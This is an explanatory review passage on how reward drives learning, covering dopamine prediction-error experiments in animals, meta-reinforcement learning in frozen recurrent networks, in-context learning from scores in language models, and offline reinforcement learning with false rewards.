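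The burst therefore contributes to ordinary learning of this kind, as well as being able to produce learning when an experimenter adds it. How much it contributes is harder to say. If inhibition pushes firing below its resting rate, it adds a negative error as well as removing the positive one, and Chang's results show that a negative error can weaken a cue by itself. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* also notes that the result fits more than one account of what the rat learns from the burst. The light might have acquired some of the tone's value, or the rat might have learned that the light leads to the tone and the tone leads to food.

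A more drastic test of necessity is to remove dopamine altogether. Mice genetically altered so that their neurons cannot make dopamine barely move or eat without treatment. Robinson and colleagues (2005) gave some of these mice caffeine, which made them active enough to run a T-shaped maze, and later tested them after a drug had restored their dopamine. The researchers concluded that the mice had learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, but needed dopamine to pursue the food. This resembles the latent learning of Blodgett's unfed rats.

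Caffeine may have partly replaced the missing dopamine, because it blocks receptors whose effects oppose those of dopamine on some neurons in the striatum. Other learning systems may also have compensated in an animal that grew up without dopamine. Neither explanation supports the claim that all learning about rewards requires a burst of dopamine, since caffeine in the bloodstream has nothing like the timing of a prediction error. Kim and colleagues, whose results support the theory, also accept that dopamine is not necessary for all reinforcement learning.

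### Associations without value

In the temporal-difference theory, the error changes a single number, the value of whatever came before it. A high value marks a cue as good but doesn't specify whether it leads to sucrose, water or another cue. None of the experiments so far tests whether dopamine drives learning of this kind of value. A rat that goes to the food port when it hears a sound may find the sound attractive in itself, or it may expect food.

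Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, separated these possibilities by testing each rat in two ways. They measured how much the rat expected food by how long it spent in the food port during a cue, and they measured the cue's value by whether the rat would press a lever just to hear or see it. Researchers also use the lever test for cues paired with drugs. Animals normally keep pressing for a cue after the food paired with it loses its appeal, which suggests that the test measures a stored value and not an expectation of that food.

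The first of their three experiments used blocking with cues that had not yet been paired with food. Eight rats with light-sensitive dopamine neurons, and eight controls without them, learned that a visual cue came before a sound, X. The experimenters then added a second sound, C, to the visual cue. Because the visual cue already predicted X, blocking should have kept the rats from learning that C also came before X. On these trials, the rats with light-sensitive neurons received one second of stimulation just as X began. On other trials, the added sound was D, and the stimulation came two to three minutes later, too late to affect learning about D. The experimenters then paired X with food.

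In the test, the stimulated rats spent more time in the food port during C than during D, and the controls did not. C had never come before food, so the stimulated rats must have used the links from C to X and from X to food. Yet they pressed the lever no more for C than for D, and no more than the controls did. The same rats pressed readily for X, so the lever test could detect value. The burst had caused the rats to learn what came after C without making C valuable.

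A second experiment was designed to distinguish the two theories. Rats that have seen one neutral cue follow another about a dozen times will look for food at the first cue after the second has been paired with food. This effect fades if the rats see the two cues together many more times, apparently because they come to treat the second cue as different when it appears without the first. If a burst speeds up this kind of learning, 12 pairings with stimulation should have the same effect as many more without it, and rats should look for food less. If the burst adds value, they should look more. Sharpe and colleagues found that the stimulated rats did not show the usual effect. Stimulation might instead have disrupted learning, but their third experiment makes that less likely. In that experiment, rats had to learn that a visual cue reversed which of two sounds led to food. Rats that received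 bursts after the visual cue learned the rule faster, but after 280 stimulated trials they pressed the lever for that cue no more than the controls.

This behaviour looks like model-based learning. The burst appears to have strengthened entries in something like the transition table that can explain latent learning, which a learner that stores only values doesn't have. Natural dopamine release is at least consistent with this. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that as rats learned relations between neutral cues, dopamine release in two parts of the striatum correlated with the rats' errors in predicting those cues. When the researchers added food to the task, the release correlated with errors in predicting food.

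Defenders of the value account can cite an experiment on monkeys. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), Stauffer, Lak and colleagues let two monkeys choose between unfamiliar pictures. One picture led to juice, and the other to the same amount of juice plus a burst of dopamine. After about ten trials the monkeys preferred the picture that came with the burst. Stimulating the side of the brain without light-sensitive neurons had no effect. Six of the eight dopamine neurons the experimenters tested also responded more strongly to the picture that predicted stimulation. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) interprets these results and the unblocking result in rats as effects of an artificial positive reward prediction error.

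The monkeys could still have come to prefer the picture without storing a value for it. Choosing it continued to produce the burst, so they only had to learn which picture led to the better outcome. In Sharpe's lever test, by contrast, the rats got only the cue. However, the evidence that the cues had no value is that tests on groups of 6 to 14 rats found no difference, and these tests could have missed a small amount of value. Sharpe and colleagues also found that rats would press a lever for the stimulation itself. They mention another study in which a cue did acquire value after many direct pairings with stimulation and no other event. They conclude that dopamine's effects depend on circumstances such as how long the release lasts and whether it coincides with something the animal can learn about. This claim is narrower than their paper's title, and the evidence supports it better.

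### Looking back from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022) questioned whether animals learn from prediction errors. On their account, when something important happens, an animal looks back for what usually came before it rather than comparing each reward with a forecast, and dopamine signals that an event warrants this search for its cause.

These two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a light comes on 100 times, food follows it 10 times, and food never comes without the light. The light is a poor predictor in the forward direction, since food follows it only 10% of the time, but in the backward direction, it came before every meal. An animal trying to learn what causes food should pay attention to the light, and it can learn this by updating its memory only when food arrives, which happens much less often than the light.

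Jeong and colleagues tested the two accounts where their predictions differ. In one test, mice received drops of sucrose at unpredictable times with no cue. A prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect occasional sucrose in that place. Instead, the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, as the retrospective model predicted. These results come from recordings, so by themselves they are better evidence of what the dopamine signal follows than of what it causes.

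Qian and colleagues responded with a task designed to decide between the accounts. If a cue is always followed by a reward but the experimenter adds extra rewards between trials, animals respond less to the cue. Suppose 10 rewards follow the cue and 10 extra ones do not. The cue then precedes only half of all rewards, whether the extra ones come without warning or after a different cue. A simple retrospective learner, which looks back from rewards to the cues before them, should therefore reduce its response to the original cue equally in both cases. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened responding more. This is consistent with a forward-looking learner, because unannounced rewards lead the animal to expect food at any time, so the cue adds less information. Extra rewards with their own cue do not create this expectation.

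*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective model by arguing that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same. If so, when a second cue announces the extra rewards, every reward still follows "a cue", and this protects the original cue. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless its supporters can measure how far an animal treats the two cues as the same.

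A more distinctive prediction concerns timing. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that, across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the previous one, and their dopamine responses changed at the same pace as their behaviour. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so an hour of training produces about the same learning either way. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate instead predicts more learning in an hour with more pairings of cue and reward, because each pairing counts equally. The retrospective model explains the proportionality found in mice. A prediction-error model could reproduce it if its learning rate also depended on the time between rewards, but defenders would then have to explain where that dependence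 comes from.

Even if Jeong and colleagues are right, reward still has a causal role in learning, because it would prompt the animal to work out what came before it. The dispute is therefore about the calculation that follows a reward.

### A signal that sets the size of the update

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) starts from the policy-gradient methods that Williams introduced. It suggests that dopamine controls how much an animal learns from each trial, while a different signal determines the direction. Setting the learning rate is easy to confuse with signalling an error, because a higher learning rate and a larger error both produce a larger change.

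The two hypotheses predict opposite effects from an artificial burst of dopamine when performance is worse than expected. Suppose the error on a trial is −0.5. If dopamine carries the error, a burst of +1 turns it into +0.5, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If dopamine sets the learning rate, a burst that doubles the rate turns a change of −0.5 into one of −1, and the animal becomes even less likely to repeat it.

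Coddington and colleagues followed nine thirsty mice as they learned that a half-second tone, followed by a one-second pause, came before sweetened water. The water arrived whatever the mice did, but over hundreds of trials they collected it faster by preparing for it and reacting more quickly when it came. A simple model that directly adjusted behaviour fitted the mice better than a comparable model that learned the value of the tone. The researchers then built a more detailed network based on Williams's REINFORCE. Its error measured how quickly the animal collected the water compared with what it expected, and a separate dopamine-like signal scaled each update. Versions in which the dopamine-like signal carried the error performed significantly worse.

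Differences between the mice also fitted this model. Those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it several hundred trials later, with a correlation of 0.81. Simulated learners with stronger initial responses to the water also ended up slower. In the mice, the early response did not predict how strongly dopamine neurons later responded to the tone, as it might have if a larger error had taught the mice to value the tone more. Coddington and colleagues then stimulated and inhibited dopamine neurons at strengths matched to natural bursts, and report several effects that their model produced but value learning would not.

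Some of the earlier experiments are hard to reconcile with this proposal. A learning rate multiplies an error, so changing it has no effect when the error is zero. If the reward was fully predicted in Steinberg's experiment, raising the learning rate should not have taught the rats anything about the new cue. Kim's mice learned to poke for a pulse of light when no other reward was available, so something had to make poking better than not poking, and the dopamine burst is the obvious candidate. Coddington and colleagues could reply that the error in their model concerns the animal's performance, and that this error may not be zero even when the animal expects the food. Performance is harder to define in Kim's task, where the mice had nothing to collect. It seems more likely that dopamine can influence both the direction and the size of an update than only one of them.

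### An error about actions

Dopamine neurons also differ in where they send their signals. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues studied those that reach the tail of the striatum. Mice started each trial by poking a central port, then heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones that indicated whether to choose the left or right port for a reward. When the researchers destroyed these dopamine neurons before training, the mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the control mice, although they moved between the ports just as quickly.

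Dopamine in the tail rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It showed no significant response to a reward that was larger or smaller than expected, so it did not behave like a reward prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that it signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a low tone predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5, a left turn produces an error of 0.5, and once the strength reaches 0.9, the error is only 0.1. As this account requires, the signal shrank over training and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same movement.

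The researchers also stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice made a choice. The mice became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Stimulating at the time of the outcome did not bias them, and neither did stimulating the ventral striatum, where dopamine does resemble a reward prediction error. The effect in the tail resembles Thorndike's law of exercise, in which repetition alone strengthens a response.

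Neither the law of exercise nor the action prediction error can explain how an animal finds the better option. A mouse that goes left 60% of the time strengthens that habit whether or not food is on the left. Greenstreet and colleagues accept this. In their model, a reward prediction error guides the mouse towards the right choice, and the action prediction error stabilises that choice once the mouse makes it consistently. The result is therefore compatible with the original theory as an account of the ventral striatum, but not of dopamine everywhere. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) gives reward a larger role. It found that errors in the predicted value of actions could capture the main dopamine signals across several parts of the striatum, with differences between regions.

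### What a burst of dopamine is enough for

The stimulation experiments show that, in particular settings, a brief dopamine burst at the right moment is enough to make a mouse repeat an action, make a rat learn about a cue that would otherwise be blocked, or link one neutral cue with another. In each case, the animal was awake and attentive, the burst came close to an event or action, and the rest of the brain was intact. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) describes the effects of stimulation and inhibition as compatible with a teaching function in reinforcement learning. Long and Masmanidis go further and argue that natural dopamine signals matter more for learning than for producing moment-to-moment movement, because stimulation often changes movement on only some trials and has limited effects on fast activity in the striatum.

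These findings don't show that ordinary learning always depends on such a burst. Maes's inhibition weakened second-order conditioning, and Greenstreet's mice learned less well without dopamine in the tail of the striatum, but neither result shows that an animal without the signal could learn nothing. The signal may be necessary for learning at a normal speed without being necessary for learning at all. Whether it is necessary could also differ between a mouse finding out where food is and one acquiring a habit over thousands of trials.

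There is less agreement about what the signal contains. Dudhabhate and Costa think some findings that don't seem to fit the standard model require only changes to it. For example, dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the prediction error should apparently be zero. A temporal-difference model can produce this climb if value rises increasingly steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. Several groups explain this by proposing that the brain makes parallel value predictions for different kinds of reward, instead of a single prediction.

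Dudhabhate and Costa do not think such adjustments can explain how dopamine supports learning of associations between cues that have no connection with reward. They expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. In one possibility they describe, dopamine neurons would still signal prediction errors, but about many features of the world, and an unexpected reward would be only one of the events that can make an animal learn.

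## Networks that learn from reward after their weights are frozen

A network whose connections no longer change can still learn from reward if it has a memory and receives the reward as an input. Most explanations of the dopamine experiments assume instead that reward teaches an animal by changing the connections between its neurons. Two research groups demonstrated learning without such changes in artificial networks in 2016. Language models can also improve within a single prompt when they see their past attempts and scores, although it is much less clear that the scores cause the improvement.

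### One learning algorithm inside another

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same design. Both trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state works as a memory that changes with every input, even if the weights stay the same.

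The design has two loops. In the outer loop, the network faces thousands of related tasks, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the total reward it earns in each. In the inner loop, the network works on a single task and receives its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

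Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step *t*, θ is the weights, and $a$ and $r$ are the action and reward. Some tasks add other inputs, such as the current observation. The experimenters reset the hidden state at the start of each task, so the network begins with general information about tasks of this kind, stored in its weights, but none about which task it faces. If different tasks require different actions, the network can get a high total reward only by using early rewards to choose later actions. The outer loop therefore tends to produce weights that make the hidden state respond usefully to reward. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning algorithm produces another.

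Reward thus affects behaviour by changing θ during training and by changing $h_t$ whenever the network acts. After the weights are frozen, new rewards can affect behaviour only through $h_t$.

### One episode with two arms

The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise gives 0. Wang and colleagues drew a new pair of probabilities between 0 and 1 for each episode and let the network choose an arm 100 times. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

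Suppose that in one of these episodes the left arm pays 25% of the time and the right arm 75%. An ideal learner that considers every probability equally likely at first would estimate an arm's chance of paying as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of times it has tried the arm and *k* the number of times the arm has paid. An episode might begin like this:

| Trial | Choice | Payment | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
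|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the first payment had been 1, the estimate for the left arm would have risen to 0.67, and the learner would have had reason to stay there. A trained network can change its choice in the same way with identical weights, because the payment enters its hidden state. Nobody gives the network the formula, but according to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if the outer loop reaches its optimum, the frozen network mimics the best possible policy for tasks drawn from the training distribution. That policy also accounts for what the learner could gain by trying an uncertain arm.

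The weights determine what the network infers from a reward. In another version of the task, the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so each arm gave information about the other. If one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, a single unrewarded trial on the left arm means there is a 0.9 probability that the right arm is better. Networks trained on these linked arms found the better arm faster than networks trained on independent ones.

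With independent arms, the frozen network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems. These results average the best five of 100 training settings. Duan and colleagues tested their network with more arms. With 10 arms and 100 choices, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 choices, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index.

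### Cutting each route separately

Wang and colleagues also removed the reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task. The outer loop could still use reward to train the weights, but no weights could beat chance on these tasks without reward as an input. Across new bandits, each arm gives a reward half the time on average, so a network that can't observe its rewards averages 0.5 per trial whatever it does.

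To find out why their network had fallen behind with 50 arms, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network by supervised learning to imitate the choices of the Gittins index. This training used no reward to score the network's own actions, yet the network matched the Gittins index on new bandits. A network can therefore learn to learn from reward without reward-driven training. But the Gittins index had chosen its arms in response to payments, so the network could learn how to use payments from those choices instead of by trial and error.

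The network needs information about reward to learn, but this need not come as a number labelled "reward". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) point out in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that any signal closely correlated with reward would do, such as the taste of juice. In a bandit task, deleting the reward input is a decisive test of whether the network depends on this information, because nothing else reveals the reward. In a richer task, a network might still learn without that input by using another clue.

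### False signals to a frozen network

The 2018 paper applies the two-loop design to the brain. It proposes that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex and related areas over many tasks, and that the activity of this network then does the fast learning within each task. Dopamine could also carry information about recent rewards to the network.

To explore that possibility, the researchers simulated an experiment on rats by Stopper and colleagues. A safe arm always paid 1. A risky arm paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, so it was worth 0.5 or 2 on average. The part of the network that chose between them received the reward prediction error as an input in place of the reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights and falsified this input in three ways:

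- When the risky arm paid, they subtracted 4 from the error, as if it had paid nothing.
- When the network chose the safe arm, they subtracted 1, which likewise cancelled its payment.
- When the risky arm failed to pay, they added 1, as if it had paid as much as the safe arm.

The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had when Stopper and colleagues suppressed or triggered dopamine. It chose an arm less often when that arm's signal was lowered, and chose the risky arm more often when its failures came with a positive signal. The third change is large enough to reverse which arm appears better. If the extra 1 is counted as reward, the risky arm's apparent value in the condition where it is rarely rewarded rises from 0.5 to 1.375, above the safe arm's 1. The arms' actual rewards had not changed, so the frozen network was responding to the signal it received rather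 than to the rewards it obtained.

This suggests another interpretation of some dopamine stimulation experiments, in which a dopamine burst acts as input to an already trained circuit instead of changing its connections. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the rats' choices, not that the rats' brains used it. Lasting changes in connections would more easily explain a preference that persists for days after the session.

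The learned algorithm can also differ in kind from the one that trained it. In another simulation, each of two choices usually led to a different place, but 20% of the time it led to the other choice's usual place. One place gave rewards much more often than the other. When an unusual transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner tends to repeat its choice, whereas a model-based learner, which knows the transition probabilities, switches because the other choice reaches the rewarded place more often. The frozen network switched, so its behaviour looked model-based even though a model-free algorithm had trained it.

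In these early experiments, only 14 of 50 networks with the same design reached the best performance when the task involved pairs of unfamiliar images. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) concluded that recurrent networks of this kind came close to the best algorithms on simple tasks but needed further work on complex ones. Neuroscientists have continued to study the biological proposal. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) focuses on one part of the prefrontal cortex.

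Researchers have also studied in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers can access a whole history directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compared how such networks represent small mazes with real rewards and with every reward in their history set to zero. The reported difference was that real rewards sometimes pushed the representation of the rewarded place further from those of other places. This suggests that the networks could represent much of a maze's layout without reward, similar to what Tolman proposed for rats.

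### Scores in a prompt

A language model can also receive reward as an observation. An experimenter puts the model's earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt, asks for another attempt, adds that one with its score, and repeats. The weights never change. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Bandits were also an early test for language models. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) cites several such studies, including Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) and Monea and colleagues (2025), and summarizes them as showing that language models often needed artificial help with bandits and still could not compete with standard algorithms. Wang's and Duan's small networks did much better, but they had trained on thousands of bandits. General-purpose language models may never have had comparable training pressure to learn how to use a series of rewards.

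Song and colleagues got better results on tasks that suit language models. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and the same model with a different prompt rated each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. The instructions alternated between asking for a completely different solution and asking for one that would score higher. After 50 attempts per problem, the model had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though the experimenters used the true answers to pick the best one. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work without a score, solved 47%.

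Two ablations suggest that the scores contributed. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and it was also significantly worse when they removed the rewards and always asked for a different solution. However, neither change isolates the information in the score. In the Game of 24, a zero means that the goal is out of reach, so setting every reward to zero marks even the model's best steps as hopeless. The second ablation removes the request for a higher-scoring answer along with the rewards. Random scores under the original instructions would have been a cleaner test.

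### Learning from the score or copying the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model, its earlier attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science. The scores shown with the attempts were true, inverted, random or missing. Inverting the scores gave the best attempt the lowest score and the worst the highest.

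The model did better in all four conditions than it did without any earlier attempts. Inverted scores led to slightly worse results than true ones on the programming problems, while random and missing scores worked about as well as true ones. On one programming benchmark, MBPP+, true scores beat random ones by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098). With only 40 tasks per benchmark, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from true scores, but it shows that much of the improvement didn't require scores.

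The researchers then gave six models the same five attempts at each problem and changed only the scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement with true scores, 133 improved but did no better than with random or inverted scores, and 14 did best with true scores. The low count of 14 is weaker evidence that the models ignored the scores than it appears, because the researchers classed ties as insensitive to reward. If the scores made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would have come first by chance in about a third of the 147 combinations that improved, or 49. Ties therefore seem to have been common, perhaps because several conditions solved the same problem completely.

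Their measurements of copying are more informative. They showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts and counted how often its new program had the same structure as an earlier one:

| What the prompt contained | Matched any earlier attempt | Matched the best attempt | Matched the worst attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without scores | 34.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with true scores | 30.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
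| Attempts with every score set to zero | about 27% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| True scores and an instruction not to repeat failures | about 30% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Showing the model the attempts doubled its rate of copying, and telling it that they had all failed barely reduced that rate. True scores made the model copy the best attempt more often than the worst, but order had a larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with its score unchanged, raised its copying rate from 3% to more than 13%.

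Kwon and colleagues put the effect of a score at about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt, measured by how much each changed the log-probability of the worst attempt. This figure compares an inverted score with no score. Comparing the inverted score with the true one gives a change of 0.114, which is 27% of the 0.416 change produced by showing the attempt.

Copying working solutions cannot be the whole explanation either, because programs with shuffled lines, or with an error that stopped them from running, helped about as much as intact ones. Attempts at a different problem helped much less, with an average score of 0.122 on MBPP compared with 0.245 for the model's own history. The earlier attempts may mainly have shown the model what a relevant answer looks like. Min and colleagues found something similar in ordinary in-context learning in 2022, where models still performed well when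 the labels on the examples were random.

### When a score can make a difference

Kwon and colleagues conclude that presenting raw attempts with scores is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. This fits their own experiments but doesn't fully explain Song and colleagues' results. The gap between 90% and 47% in the Game of 24 is too large to attribute to revision alone, unless the instructions to explore account for most of it.

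One relevant difference between the studies is how precisely the scores assign credit. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues put a reward beside each action. In one example, focusing on the water earned 66 points while most other actions earned none, so the model could identify which step to repeat. Kwon and colleagues gave only a total for each completed episode, so the model had to infer which of many actions earned it. Song and colleagues also mostly used larger models, while Kwon and colleagues tested none known to exceed 100 billion parameters. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately while randomising the scores.

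Self-revision explains more of the improvement in some tasks than in others. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% with scored attempts and 43.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in thirty. With extended reasoning on, Self-Refine did better, solving 83.3% compared with 80%. These results give little reason to think the numerical scores caused the improvement in mathematics.

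Copying is harder to use as an explanation for a test in which the model had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. The reward measured overlap with the real abstract. Scored attempts kept improving over 200 rounds, while independent sampling and Reflexion, a method based on written self-criticism, soon levelled off. The model couldn't have recalled these abstracts, so the scores were the obvious source of information about their wording. Song and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the heads they examined gave significantly more or less weight to high-scoring responses. This shows that the model distinguishes between responses with different scores, but not that the distinction improves its next answer.

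The wording of the score can matter too. In ScienceWorld, inverting the numbers made no clear difference, but when Kwon and colleagues replaced them with labels from "failure" to "success", inverted labels did worse than true ones. A score can also help without the model having to interpret it, when a program uses the score to choose what the model sees. On the programming problems, prompts filled with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than those filled with the lowest-scoring ones.

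Other methods use the evaluation to rewrite the prompt. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) tested one by inverting 20%, 40% or 60% of the external evaluations. If correct evaluations count as +1 and inverted ones as −1, the average signal is 0.6, 0.2 or −0.2. The method's ability to improve the prompt declined at 60%, when the evaluations were misleading on average. Even then, feedback on individual turns of the conversation, which did not depend on the external evaluation, partly offset the decline.

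## Agents trained on recorded data with wrong rewards

Some agents learn a task well from recordings in which every reward is wrong. This happens in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and makes no new trials. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as attractive when trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. A hospital, for example, has records of past treatments but can't let a program experiment on patients.

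Each recorded step consists of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. An experimenter can therefore overwrite the rewards without changing the recorded behaviour, which is rarely possible with animals.

### Why offline algorithms are pessimistic

An offline learner cannot check its guesses. Suppose the hospital's records contain 100 uses of treatment A, of which 70 succeeded, and two uses of treatment B, both successful. A learner that compares success rates will choose B. It would soon find out whether B is better if it could try B on more patients, but an offline learner can use only the recorded data.

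The problem is worse in tasks with many steps. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the estimate for an action that never appears in the data may be the number the learner started with. If that number is high, the learner treats the action as the best one, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

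Most modern offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic: they avoid actions that the data do not cover. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty from each estimate,

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *s*, and the penalty Γ is large where there are few recordings. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ for *n* recordings, treatment A scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and treatment B scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, so the learner chooses A. Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or rule out rare actions. Learners that can run new trials often do the opposite. They raise their estimates for uncertain actions, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so that they try those actions and learn more about them.

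### Good scores from false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, and two others, IQL and CQL, are popular with practitioners. The fifth, Decision Transformer, imitates recorded actions but also takes a target total reward as input.

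One of the tasks was hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Its true reward increases with staying upright and with speed, and decreases slightly with effort, so the negative reward penalizes almost everything the task requires. The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes behaviour from policies of varying quality. For example, the "medium" dataset records a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" contains the varied behaviour from that policy's training.

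The table shows scores for ATAC on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert 100. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that can also fall. Falling doesn't end an attempt in Halfcheetah, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. "Imitation" is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
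|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | n/a | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | n/a | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
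| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | n/a | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored slightly higher than those trained with the true reward and far higher than those trained by imitation. They can't simply have copied the average recording, which scored only 44.3.

When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they also deleted the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell. The fairest comparison is therefore with agents trained with the true reward on data without the falls. In that comparison, agents trained with wrong rewards still do slightly better on the medium hopper data, but most of their advantage on the random hopper data disappears.

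The results on the random recordings also show that an agent can survive without doing the task well. The hopper in the recordings fell after about 22 steps on average. After training on them with negative rewards, ATAC kept the hopper upright for an average of 959 steps out of 1,000 but scored only 30.5.

The researchers found similar results in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to insert a peg, with the goal in positions that did not appear in the recordings. Imitation succeeded 58% of the time, and ATAC with the true reward succeeded 82% of the time. ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with the three wrong rewards.

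### How staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute these results to a "survival instinct", by which they mean only that pessimism favours policies that can continue for a long time without leaving the recorded situations and actions.

Suppose a robot has to walk ten steps along a path, and the correct reward is 1 per step. The robot could also step off the path and fall, but every recording follows the path to its end. If every recorded reward is changed to −1, walking the whole path adds up to −10. A learner that guesses a value of 0 for stepping off will step off immediately. A pessimistic learner gives that unrecorded action a very low value, say −20, so it stays on the path. It also stays on the path when the recorded rewards are all zero or random, because the path then totals 0 or about 5, which is still higher than −20.

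The penalty has to be large enough. If stepping off had a value of −5, the robot would choose it over an option with a value of −10. In the experiments, the lowest value ATAC could assign was twice as bad as the worst possible total reward.

A small change to the example shows how the learner can beat imitation. Suppose that in 70 of 100 recordings the robot takes a different route, and the experimenter stops it after three steps because it is about to fall. In the other 30, it follows the long path. A robot that imitates the recordings takes the dangerous route 70% of the time. The pessimistic learner finds that this route leads to a point where the recordings stop. Under the negative reward, the route is worth −3 − 20 = −23, compared with −10 for the long path, so the learner takes the long path every time.

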